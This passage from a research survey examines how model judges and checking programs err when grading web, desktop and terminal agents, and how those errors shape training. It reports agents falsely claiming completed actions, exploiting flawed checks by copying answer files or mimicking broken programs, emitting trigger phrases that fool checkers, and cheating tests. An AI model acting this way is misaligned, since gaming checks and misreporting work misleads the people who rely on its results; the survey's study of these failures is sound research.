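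The result is consistent with SIMA 2's, because the two agents were trained differently. SIMA 2 had learned from a large collection of human play and from programmed rewards before it began to practise under Gemini, and its judge was a separate model with a rubric that people had helped to calibrate. Ashok and colleagues deliberately ruled out demonstrations and stronger teachers. Their experiment also shows why the choice of test matters, since programmed tests showed that the agent's success rate had fallen by almost half, while Gemma's verdicts on the training data gave no sign of a problem because it had accepted every attempt.

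## How often model judges agree with people

The SIMA Team calibrated their judge on human preferences but didn't report how often its verdicts match human ones. Other researchers have compared judges of web and desktop agents with people and found false positive rates from 1% to 60%, so a developer needs to know how a rate was measured before relying on it.

### How an audit works

In an audit, experts label a set of attempts as successes or failures, and the judge labels the same attempts without seeing their labels. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the judge's precision, false positive rate and *recall*, the share of real successes it accepts (100% minus the false negative rate).

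Precision matters most for filtered behaviour cloning, because the accepted attempts are the training data. But precision changes with the agent's success rate, so a developer with a different agent also needs the other two figures.

Experts make mistakes too, which limits what an audit can measure. In *AgentRewardBench*, two experts agreed about success on 89.3% of the attempts they both labelled. If they make independent mistakes at the same rate $e$, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so $e$ is 5.7%. Compared with one such expert, a flawless judge would appear to have a precision of 94% and, if 27% of the attempts succeeded, a false positive rate of about 2%. Such an audit can show that a judge's precision is only 70%, but it can't distinguish 95% from 98%. Experts who tend to make the same mistakes can also agree on a wrong label.

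When most attempts fail, high agreement is easy to reach. Two people who each accept a random 20% of attempts agree on 68% of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for the two people who guess and 1 for complete agreement.

### Twelve judges of web agents

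*AgentRewardBench*, released in April 2025, contains 1,302 attempts by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks came from five benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena. Six experts who study web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning from each attempt. They judged whether the attempt succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent repeated actions in a loop.

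The researchers then tested 12 judges. Three followed earlier designs, and the other nine were versions of a simpler judge that answers all three questions in one reply. The nine differed in the underlying model and in whether they received the final screenshot or a text description of the final page. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with those of the benchmarks' own checking programs for comparison.

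| Judge | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with page text | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL with page text | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| NNetNav, an earlier design | 52.5 | 82.4 |
| Checking programs | 83.8 | 55.9 |

No model judge reached 70% precision across the roughly 1,100 attempts in the test set. The best judge accepted about 245 real successes and 106 failures, a false positive rate of about 13%. Its precision was 94.6% on WorkArena's basic tasks, where every agent succeeded at least half the time, but 63.0% on the longer WorkArena++ tasks, where no agent succeeded more than a fifth of the time.

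The best judges were good at detecting loops but very poor at detecting side effects. The GPT-4o judge flagged 92% of the attempts that experts had marked for side effects, but experts had marked only 8% of the attempts it flagged. Filtering by the judge's side-effect labels would throw out most of the good data.

The judge also overrated some agents more than others, even on the same websites. On WebArena, it accepted 53% of Qwen2.5-VL's attempts, while the experts accepted 33%. It accepted 64% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts, while the experts accepted 55%.

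### What misled the judges

The researchers looked at failed attempts that a GPT-4o judge had marked as successful. In one, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge had no screenshot and accepted the agent's statement. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had applied it. The judge repeated this claim in its reasoning and marked the attempt as successful.

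Other mistakes were unrelated to the agent's account. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal but didn't buy it, and the judge overlooked the missing purchase. Another agent had the travel time between two places on its screen but reported the task as impossible. The judge identified the time on the screen and accepted the attempt, although the user never received an answer.

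A test with GPT-4o mini suggests that judges rely heavily on what agents write. Its precision was 60.7% when it was given only the agent's actions and reasoning. Evidence of the actual result raised this only slightly, to 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with the page text, and 62.1% with both. PAE's judge didn't receive the agent's reasoning, and its prompt included a warning that the agent's closing answer might be made up. This may have protected it from some of these errors.

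### Programs that reject valid answers

The checking programs had the highest precision in *AgentRewardBench*, but they rejected 44% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. For example, in one WebArena task, an agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the program accepted only the park's name and rejected the answer.

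Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, experts judged GPT-4o successful in 42.3% of attempts and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The programs scored Qwen2.5-VL higher, at 29.5% to GPT-4o's 25.6%. Results based on these programs, such as the WebArena scores in Lù and Reddy's experiments, may therefore be too low. Small differences between agents may also partly reflect how they phrase their answers.

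### A judge that works from a rubric

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge developed mainly at Microsoft Research and designed around four principles.

One recommendation is that the judge should score each attempt against specific criteria that don't overlap. A model writes these criteria from the instruction alone, because a model that had seen the attempt tended to write criteria that favored it. Earlier rubrics also included requirements the user hadn't asked for. When a user asked for a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers, the rubric also included ticket prices and web links, and a good attempt scored only 5 out of 9. With the improved rubric, it scored 5 out of 6. Separate criteria also keep the judge from deducting points twice for one mistake. An agent that picks the wrong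 member of a boy band but correctly reports that person's net worth loses points only for the choice.

The judge also scores the quality of the agent's work separately from whether the user got the result. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page can get full marks for its work, even though the attempt failed. The judge therefore has to distinguish mistakes the agent could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong date, from obstacles it couldn't control, such as a sold-out product.

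Under the last principle, which concerns evidence, a model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the judge examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Judging one attempt with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls. This method caught an agent that reported an improvement of 6.2% when the page showed 2.8%.

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a new benchmark with two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Microsoft experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table compares the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges, WebJudge from Online-Mind2Web and the judge that comes with WebVoyager. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates in per cent.

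| Judge | Model | FPR, Microsoft | FNR, Microsoft | FPR, Browserbase | FNR, Browserbase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's improvement comes from its design, because giving the older judges a stronger model helped little. This is true of kappa. On Microsoft's set, the stronger model raised the kappa of WebVoyager's judge from 0.31 to 0.43 and lowered WebJudge's from 0.44 to 0.33, while the Universal Verifier reached 0.64. But kappa also counts false negatives, which precision ignores, and the stronger model raised the precision of WebVoyager's judge from about 70% to 88%.

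The Universal Verifier also depends on a strong model. When GPT-4o wrote and scored the rubrics, the verifier's false positive rate on Microsoft's set was 36%, not much lower than the 45% of WebVoyager's judge with the same model. The lowest error rates seem to require both the verifier's design and a strong model.

### When the designers test their own judge

Rosset and colleagues built the judge they tested, and they measured the false positive rate of 1% on attempts they had also used to develop it. The first author spent three weeks adjusting the prompts and code while measuring agreement on these 140 attempts. The reported rates imply that 59 of the attempts were failures. Even if the judge had accepted none of those 59, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 5%.

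The Browserbase attempts are a better test, but the judge influenced their labels. Annotators first labelled each attempt on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning and could revise their labels. They changed 34 labels, 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the judge. The table above uses the revised labels.

Some of these changes were clearly right. One annotator had accepted an attempt to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The judge's explanation cited a cheaper one visible in the same search results. But people can also abandon a correct verdict after reading a detailed argument against it, and Rosset and colleagues don't report an independent check of the changed labels.

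Their claim that the judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other depends on which labels are used. The judge's kappa with the revised labels was 0.58, similar to the 0.53–0.57 between annotators. With the original labels it was only 0.39, and the judge rejected 62% of the attempts that annotators had first considered successful. Its false positive rate was still low with the original labels, at 5%.

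Even with a false positive rate of 8%, a judge can let many failed attempts into the training data when most attempts fail. Fara-7B succeeded in only about 17 of the 106 attempts, so about 62% of the attempts the judge marked as successful had actually succeeded.

### Inspecting the application, or abstaining

A judge that sees only a recording of an attempt can't check anything the recording doesn't show. For example, a document may look correct on the screen although the agent never saved it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge investigate after the agent has finished. The judge first looks at which applications, folders and databases exist, then lists the requirements and chooses how to check each one, such as by opening a file or taking a new screenshot.

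VeriCUA's judge checks the agent's claim that it has finished and never treats it as sufficient proof. It accepts an attempt only if it has confirmed every essential requirement, and it needs two separate findings to decide that a requirement isn't met. If it can't decide either way, it abstains. In one test, an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's storage, while the two other judges accepted the attempt.

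On 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Sun and colleagues compared it with a plain judge that sees only the final screenshot and with programs that a model wrote for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The figures are percentages, and abstentions count as rejections.

| Judge | False positive rate | Precision | Recall | Cases decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain model judge | 27.9 | 68.2 | 75.0 | 100 |
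| Model-written program | 25.9 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 100 |
| VeriCUA | 13.9 | 80.3 | 71.3 | 78 |

The plain judge accepted 120 successes and 56 failures. VeriCUA accepted 114 successes and 28 failures, so it halved the number of failures in the data and lost only six successes.

The reported rates imply that VeriCUA wrongly rejected only about four of the 160 successes but abstained on about 42, more than a quarter. The judge probably abstains more often when a task leaves little trace in files or databases, so abstentions may leave the dataset with too few tasks of that kind, as well as making it smaller. On phone tasks, the judge decided only 45% of cases when it could inspect just the screen, and 82% when it could also read stored data.

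The reference labels here came from OSWorld's checking programs, which are also sometimes wrong. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives to errors in these programs. Correcting those labels would lower VeriCUA's false positive rate to about 5%. If the plain judge had accepted the same 18 attempts, the correction would lower its rate to 21%.

The advantage is less clear when the judge has only recordings. On 1,019 recorded attempts with human labels, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time, and a single-call judge using the same Gemini model was right 87.0% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.8, the single-call judge reached 89.7%. VeriCUA did better on the 284 hardest recordings, scoring 70.4% against 57.0% for the single-call judge with Gemini. Most of its benefit therefore seems to come from hard cases and from access to the machine, which takes tens of tool and model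 calls per attempt.

### Checks that reject everything

A cheaper option is to have a model write a program that checks the task, then reuse that program for every attempt. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested this with 19 models on 222 tasks that involved calling tools, changing records or fixing software. Each model was given the instruction and access to the environment. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 constructed solutions, both correct and faulty, including alternative correct solutions to the same task and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

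The models' programs rejected 79.2–96.3% of the faulty solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1–70.2% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra's programs did best overall, rejecting 94.6% of faulty solutions and accepting 67.4% of correct ones. On average, the models' programs accepted 79.2% of correct solutions for tool calls but only 27.7% for tasks that change records.

In the records of nine models, 87.9–96.0% of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. GPT-6 Astra wrote such a program for about a third of the tasks. These programs score perfectly on faulty solutions, but a dataset filtered with them would contain no attempts at those tasks.

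Yin and colleagues traced some of these failures to requirements the task didn't contain. One program had to identify a customer's three office items but left headphones off its list of office products, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine correct solutions. Another rejected any attempt that looked up the customer's dispute history, although the rules allowed this.

The models tested their programs before submitting them, but these tests often missed their faults. Of 16 faulty programs the researchers examined, eight had passed tests that used only solutions their mistaken rules allowed. The other eight had never accepted a complete correct solution. Running one known correct solution through each program would expose those that reject everything, but not those that accept that solution and reject other correct ones.

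People who write checks by hand make mistakes too. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the official checks or answer keys. In 35 of these, the program counted skipped tests as passed.

### Why the error rates differ

Precision varies partly because the agents succeeded at different rates. The table adds PAE's own audit and shows what each judge's precision would be if its error rates stayed the same and the agent succeeded 20% of the time. All figures are percentages, and some are calculated from the published rates.

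| Judge and test | Agents' success rate | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 20% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, PAE | 25 | 6 | 83 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, *AgentRewardBench* | 27 | 13 | 70 | 61 |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, Browserbase set | 16 | 60 | 22 | 27 |
| Universal Verifier, Browserbase set | 16 | 8 | 62 | 68 |
| Universal Verifier, Microsoft set | 58 | 1 | 99 | 94 |
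| Plain judge, OSWorld | 44 | 28 | 68 | 40 |
| VeriCUA, OSWorld | 44 | 14 | 80 | 56 |

The GPT-4o judge and the plain OSWorld judge have nearly the same precision in their own tests. The OSWorld judge accepts failures twice as often, but the agent it judges succeeds more often, which raises its precision.

The remaining differences depend partly on how convincing the failures are. Rosset and colleagues compared the official judge of another benchmark, WebTailBench, with the Universal Verifier. If the Universal Verifier's verdicts are taken as correct, the official judge accepted 25% of Fara-7B's failures but 49% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 succeeded 40% of the time and Fara-7B 23%, yet the official judge's precision was only slightly higher for GPT-5, at 53% compared with 50%. It would have reached 69% if the false positive rate had stayed at 25%. Many of the agents in PAE's audit were weak, and their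 failures may have been easy to recognise, which could help explain the low false positive rate of the judge in that audit.

A judge's agreement with people also depends on the evidence it sees. OSWorld's plain judge had one screenshot, the GPT-4o judge had the agent's possibly misleading reasoning, and VeriCUA could open the files. An audit of one set-up is weak evidence about another, even if both use the same model.

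The audits also define success differently. The experts said the agent that found the cereal but didn't buy it had failed. Under the Universal Verifier's rules, an agent that stops just before payment succeeds if the user hasn't given explicit permission to pay. The rules also usually treat an unrequested item in the cart as a failure, while *AgentRewardBench* records side effects separately from success.

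A Microsoft expert reviewed 30 attempts labelled as successes in *AgentRewardBench* and rejected eight of them, or 27%. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. If the expert's standard would also rule out 27% of the labelled successes that the GPT-4o judge accepted, the judge's precision by that standard would be about 51% instead of 70%.

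## What the judge's mistakes do to the trained agent

Training changes the agent's attempts, so a judge's error rates can drift from those measured in an audit. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter.

### An agent that gets better, then worse

Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts at shopping tasks, and the judge accepts 85% of these. In another 10%, the agent fails but looks successful, for instance because it ends with a detailed report about a product it never put in the cart. The judge accepts 95% of these because it finds the report more convincing than a screenshot of a full cart. The other 70% are plain failures, and the judge accepts 5% of them. In each round, the agent makes many attempts and then learns to reproduce the accepted ones exactly, in the same proportions. All figures in the table are percentages.

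| Rounds of training | Real successes | Failures that look like success | Plain failures | Share of all failures accepted | Share of all attempts accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 16 | 30 |
| 1 | 57 | 32 | 12 | 71 | 79 |
| 2 | 61 | 38 | 1 | 93 | 88 |
| 3 | 59 | 41 | 0 | 95 | 89 |
| 4 | 56 | 44 | 0 | 95 | 89 |

Out of the first 100 attempts, the judge accepts 17 real successes, 9.5 convincing failures and 3.5 plain ones. Real successes make up 17 of these 30, so the agent succeeds 57% of the time after one round. The share of convincing failures also more than triples, but the agent still improves because plain failures mostly disappear. After two rounds, hardly any plain failures are left. Convincing failures then start to replace real successes, because the judge accepts convincing failures more often.

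Each round multiplies the ratio of real successes to convincing failures by 0.85/0.95, so after $n$ rounds the ratio is $2 \times (0.85/0.95)^n$. Convincing failures outnumber real successes after seven rounds. After 19 rounds, the agent succeeds less often than it did before training, while the judge accepts 93% of its attempts.

The best time to stop was after the second round, but the acceptance rate doesn't show this because it keeps rising. An audit before training wouldn't have given much warning either, because the judge accepts 16% of failures at the start, about the same share as the better judges of web agents do in published tests.

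### Youden's index and the direction of learning

*Youden's index*, $J$, is the share of successes that a judge accepts (its true positive rate) minus the share of failures that it accepts (its false positive rate). A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1. A judge that accepts successes and failures equally often has a $J$ of 0, and one that accepts failures more often than successes has a negative $J$.

If the agent reproduces the accepted attempts exactly, as in the example, $J$ determines whether it improves. Let $p$ be its success rate and $a$ the share of all attempts that the judge accepts. The new success rate $p'$ is the share of real successes among the accepted attempts, and a little algebra gives

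$$p' - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,J}{a}.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the success rate rises if $J$ is positive and falls if it is negative. In the first round of the example, $J$ is 0.69 and the gain is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.69 / 0.3$, or 37 percentage points.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, prove a similar result for GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. On average, a real success earns $J/\sigma$ more credit than a failure, where $\sigma = \sqrt{a(1-a)}$ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts. With a learning rate $\eta$, the success rate then changes over training time $t$ as

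$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Again, whether the agent's success rate rises or falls depends only on $J$. If $J$ is positive, however small, the success rate eventually approaches 100%, and the judge's errors affect only how fast the agent learns. If $J = 0$, the agent makes no systematic progress, and if $J$ is negative, its success rate falls towards zero.

A judge that sometimes rejects successes can still slow learning a lot. After an amount of training $t$, once failures are rare, the failure rate falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ with a perfect judge but only $1/t$ with this one. Ten times as much training with the imperfect judge therefore cuts the failure rate to a tenth, instead of a hundredth.

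Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting the verdicts while training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

The theory assumes that the judge's errors are random, so every failure has the same chance of being accepted. It also assumes that the agent sometimes succeeds, since training can't reinforce successes that never happen. The basic formula describes the average over many attempts and leaves out common additions, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

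The worked example breaks the first assumption, because the judge accepts 95% of one kind of failure and 5% of the other. As plain failures disappear, the average failure becomes more convincing. $J$ falls from 0.69 to 0.14 after one round and to −0.08 after two, when the success rate begins to fall. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but their formula then gives only the direction of change at that moment. The value of $J$ before training is therefore a poor guide to where the agent ends up. In the example, the kind of attempt the judge accepts most often eventually dominates. To be safe in the long run, the judge must accept real successes more often than any kind of failure the agent can produce. This is much stricter than requiring a positive $J$.

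### Which kind of mistake costs more

Two judges with the same $J$ can improve an agent by very different amounts. Suppose a strict judge accepts 40% of successes and 10% of failures, while a lenient one accepts 90% and 60%. Both have a $J$ of 0.3. If an agent that succeeds 15% of the time learns to reproduce the accepted attempts, its success rate rises to 41% with the strict judge but only to 21% with the lenient one. The strict judge accepts less than a quarter as many attempts, but a larger share of them are successes.

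Under GRPO the difference is smaller, because the agent also learns from rejected attempts. At this success rate, the formula predicts that the agent will at first improve about a third faster with the strict judge. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, the agent also did better with a stricter judge. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers*, which compares these results with others, reports that an agent trained with $J = 0.3$ scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With correct verdicts it scored 20.8.

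In an older study, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave agents a written walkthrough for each of three game environments, including Montezuma's Revenge. A vision-language model compared the agent's behavior with the current instruction and rewarded close matches. These judge models had been trained on expert play, but they also gave high scores to examples that the researchers had altered so that they no longer matched, such as by adding "do not" to an instruction or swapping the order of two tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards even for falling off cliffs.

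These rewards lowered the agent's score in some games. In a grid world, an agent without them scored 24.9, while two agents, each with a different judge, scored 12.4 and 19.4. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the agent without them scored 16.8 and the other two scored 9.4 and 10.8.

To separate the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues then added errors to a perfect judge. For false negatives, they removed the reward from a percentage of the places where the agent should have earned one. For false positives, they kept every correct reward but added a small, one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering the same percentage of the map. The agents did worse with false positives than with false negatives.

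The two percentages aren't equivalent, though, because a map has far more places than goals, so 10% of the map produces many more errors than 10% of the goals. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks, which are long and offer few rewards, may exaggerate the harm of false positives. They add that rewarding partly correct attempts can help an agent explore. AGILE's agent had benefited in this way early in training, when its judge rewarded such attempts.

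One remedy was to give a reward only once per instruction, and only for a very close match. This raised the score in the grid world from 12.4 to 31.2 with one of the judges, but made almost no difference in Montezuma's Revenge. A stricter judge removes misleading rewards, but the agent may then get too few rewards to learn from.

### Random errors in coding rewards

Programming suits such experiments because researchers can run tests to get nearly correct verdicts and then corrupt them by a known amount. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. They reversed every test result for every attempt at a certain percentage of problems, which they chose again each time the problems came up in training. They measured the model's reward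 on 90 other problems using correct verdicts.

The model scored 89.0 when trained on judgements without errors, on a scale where 100 means passing every test. Its score stayed within one point of that at error rates up to 20%, was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. These figures are imprecise because each setting had only three to six training runs. At 20%, the true difference could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

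The result depends on how the errors are distributed, even when their rate stays the same. The table shows final scores with 10% errors.

| What the researchers reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results for all attempts at a problem | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's result for all attempts at a problem | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All results for one attempt | 86.3 | 83.5 |
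| Single test results | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| (Model before training) | 48.7 | 60.9 |

Errors that affected all attempts at a problem together tended to do less damage, though most of these rows rest on one or two runs. This is because GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail. If the judge wrongly accepts all eight, they earn the same reward and none gets any credit, just as with correct verdicts. If it wrongly accepts only one, that attempt gets a credit of +2.6 and the other seven get −0.4, so the model learns to imitate the accepted failure.

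When the group contains both successes and failures, reversing all the verdicts reverses every credit. If this happens 20% of the time, the average credit is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ times the correct one, so it still has the right sign. Filtered behaviour cloning wouldn't get this protection because it doesn't compare attempts, and it would add all eight accepted failures to the training data.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read the program and predicted which tests it would pass. The trained model's best score was 90.0 with the real tests, 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The weaker judge lowered the score far more than random errors in 30% of the groups did, though there was only one run with each judge, and the judges differed in both the number and the type of errors they made.

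Other experiments with random errors found larger losses, and Gupta and Joshi attribute some of the variation to the training set-up. One study that penalised the model for moving away from its starting point reported losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. Under such a penalty, the theory by Rad and colleagues predicts instead that the success rate settles at a level that depends on $J$, so training for longer may not make up for the judge's errors. Even without the penalty, a developer whose budget runs out early ends up with a worse agent.

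### Wrong programs that pass every time

Real errors are rarely random from one judgement to the next. A set of tests that misses a certain bug will accept the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied such errors that existed before the experiment, and fixed the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting data.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python problems in two versions that differed only in the tests used to decide the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 additional tests per problem, which another project had generated automatically. Each version was trained five times for 400 steps, and both were scored on new problems using the additional tests.

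The original tests accepted many programs that the additional ones rejected, about 15% of those that earned a reward. Training with the original tests produced rewards 8.37 points higher than training with the stricter tests. On new problems, however, training with the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher. The upper limit for the gap was 0.75 points, half the margin that Zhang had set in advance.

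Training improved the scores on new problems by only about two points in total, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment shows that these errors did little absolute damage to a small model in a short run, but not how much damage they would do in training that taught the model much more.

Not all of the disputed programs were wrong, since the additional tests also have faults. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs and classified 47.6% as wrong, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%, so the original tests did reward many real bugs. The first version of the review put the share at 68.8%, before further checks found more faults in the tests.

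The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than taught the model to look for gaps in the tests. The share didn't rise in 800-step runs with DeepSeek-Coder and Llama-3.2-1B either. The evidence is fairly strong for DeepSeek-Coder, but the Llama-3.2-1B experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

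The worked example suggests why these errors did so little harm. The original tests accept correct programs and certain wrong ones equally, so training favors neither. If the judge in the example accepted 85% of the convincing failures, the same as real successes, there would always be two successes for each convincing failure. The agent's success rate would then rise to 67% and stay there. The errors would keep it from reaching 100% but would never make it fall again. This holds only if the judge doesn't favor the failures and the agent doesn't find them easier to produce than successes.

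The wrong programs were also concentrated in some problems, making up 45.9% of rewarded programs on 77 problems but only 2.1% on the other 173. Zhang sampled 16 programs for each problem from the untrained model, ran both sets of tests on them, and could predict from the results which problems would be affected. Improving the tests for the 18 worst problems would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. A developer of web agents could similarly have people check a few accepted attempts at each type of instruction before training starts.

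### Mistakes the agent can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi explain the different results by distinguishing random errors from *systematic* ones, which depend on some property of the attempt, such as its wording. Random errors mostly delay learning, though under a limited budget they also lower the final score. The worst errors are systematic false positives that the agent can reliably trigger, which may stop its progress or destroy skills it already has.

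Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks using a checker that wrongly accepted answers with a particular trigger. When the trigger was "python", the trained model solved only 0.6% of tasks, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. When the trigger was beginning an answer with "Certainly", the success rate stopped improving at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

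The damage depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the model used it before training. Similarly, in the worked example, if convincing failures made up 0.1% of attempts at the start instead of 10%, they would take 48 rounds to outnumber the real successes, rather than seven. An audit of 100 attempts would probably miss them. They would still matter in a long training run, though a short one might end before they did.

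Models that serve as judges have unintended triggers. In one study in the synthesis, the judge tended to accept phrases that usually introduce a solution, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, most of them into empty answers that the judge accepted.

A judge can also get worse at detecting failures as the agent improves. At first, a weak judge of medical answers was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly counted as fulfilled, and this rose to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. The judge in the worked example gets worse in a similar way, accepting 16% of failures at the start and 95% by the third round. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own attempts at the beginning and end of training, and recording a more trustworthy measure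 of success alongside the judge's rewards.

Occasional correct verdicts may not repair the damage. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a correct one. When they used the correct checker every ten steps, a permanent stall became a delay, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a complete collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. If web agents behave similarly, a monthly human audit could reveal a problem but would do little to stop it.

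Retraining the judge on known triggers works better, at least for those triggers. In one experiment it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other triggers that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

An agent can also learn such behaviour from demonstrations before it practises. Researchers fine-tuned six models on recordings, only 1.2% of which contained attempts to cheat a test. Two of the models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Systems like PAE and OpenWebRL also start from another model's demonstrations, so a few false successes in those demonstrations could have a disproportionate effect.

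### Faulty tasks for terminal agents

Most of these experiments concern single answers. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work on a computer's command line over many steps, using tasks from TMax, a collection of more than 14,000 synthetic tasks with checking programs. GPT-5.4 read each task's instruction, checking program and starting files, and found at least one flaw in over 60% of the tasks. The most common flaw, in 40% of tasks, was a check that an agent could pass without doing the work.

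In one task, the agent had to transcribe scrolling text from a video. Its own transcription was far too inaccurate to pass, but it found a file with the correct text and copied that instead. In another, it had to write a replacement for a program that compares version numbers. The original was broken and always reported success, so the agent wrote a program that did the same, which passed the check because its output matched the original's. Some instructions were themselves at fault, including one whose example output was the complete correct answer.

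Other checks rejected good work. For one calculation, the formula in the instruction gave 0.664799, but the check required 0.664815. A correct Rust program failed because the check searched its code for the text "is_alphabetic", while the program used the equally suitable "is_ascii_alphabetic". In a third case, the agent set up a server as instructed, but the test sent data in a format the server wasn't built to accept.

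These false positives may be more harmful than the gaps in Zhang's tests, because an agent that learns to look for a file with the answer can do so on any task that contains one, while a bug that three tests miss on one problem doesn't help the agent with the next.

Yao and colleagues removed the flagged tasks and those that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve in two attempts, which left about 3,500. They compared an 8-billion-parameter agent trained on these with one trained on 3,500 random tasks from the original collection. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks.

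| Agent | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.5 |
| After training on random tasks | 17.7 |
| After training on filtered tasks, with a penalty for repetition | 19.4 |

Although most of its tasks were probably flawed, the agent trained on unfiltered tasks improved three-quarters as much as the one trained on filtered tasks. The remaining 1.7-point difference doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the agent trained on filtered tasks also lost reward for repeating similar commands, and this penalty noticeably improved performance in a separate comparison. With only three runs per agent, part of the difference may also be chance.

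In further experiments with models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, training on the filtered tasks gave larger gains than training on the full collection. This comparison isn't entirely controlled either, because Yao and colleagues took the results for the full collection from its developers' report and changed parts of the technical set-up.

The filtered tasks probably also contain flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 120 tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It found flaws in 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had flagged, but also in nine of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had judged sound.

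In an earlier trial with another collection of tasks, TermiGen, the agent did get worse. GPT-5.4 rated only 10% of these tasks as sound, and the agent earned partial rewards for passing some of the checks. During training, its rewards and its scores on similar tasks rose, but its scores on outside benchmarks fell. It had apparently learned to satisfy a few checks and then declare the task finished. An agent that had first trained on a larger and more varied set of demonstrations improved on the outside benchmarks under the same rewards. Yao and colleagues suggest that an agent able to do the tasks properly has less need for shortcuts.

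### Why results from Qwen may not generalise

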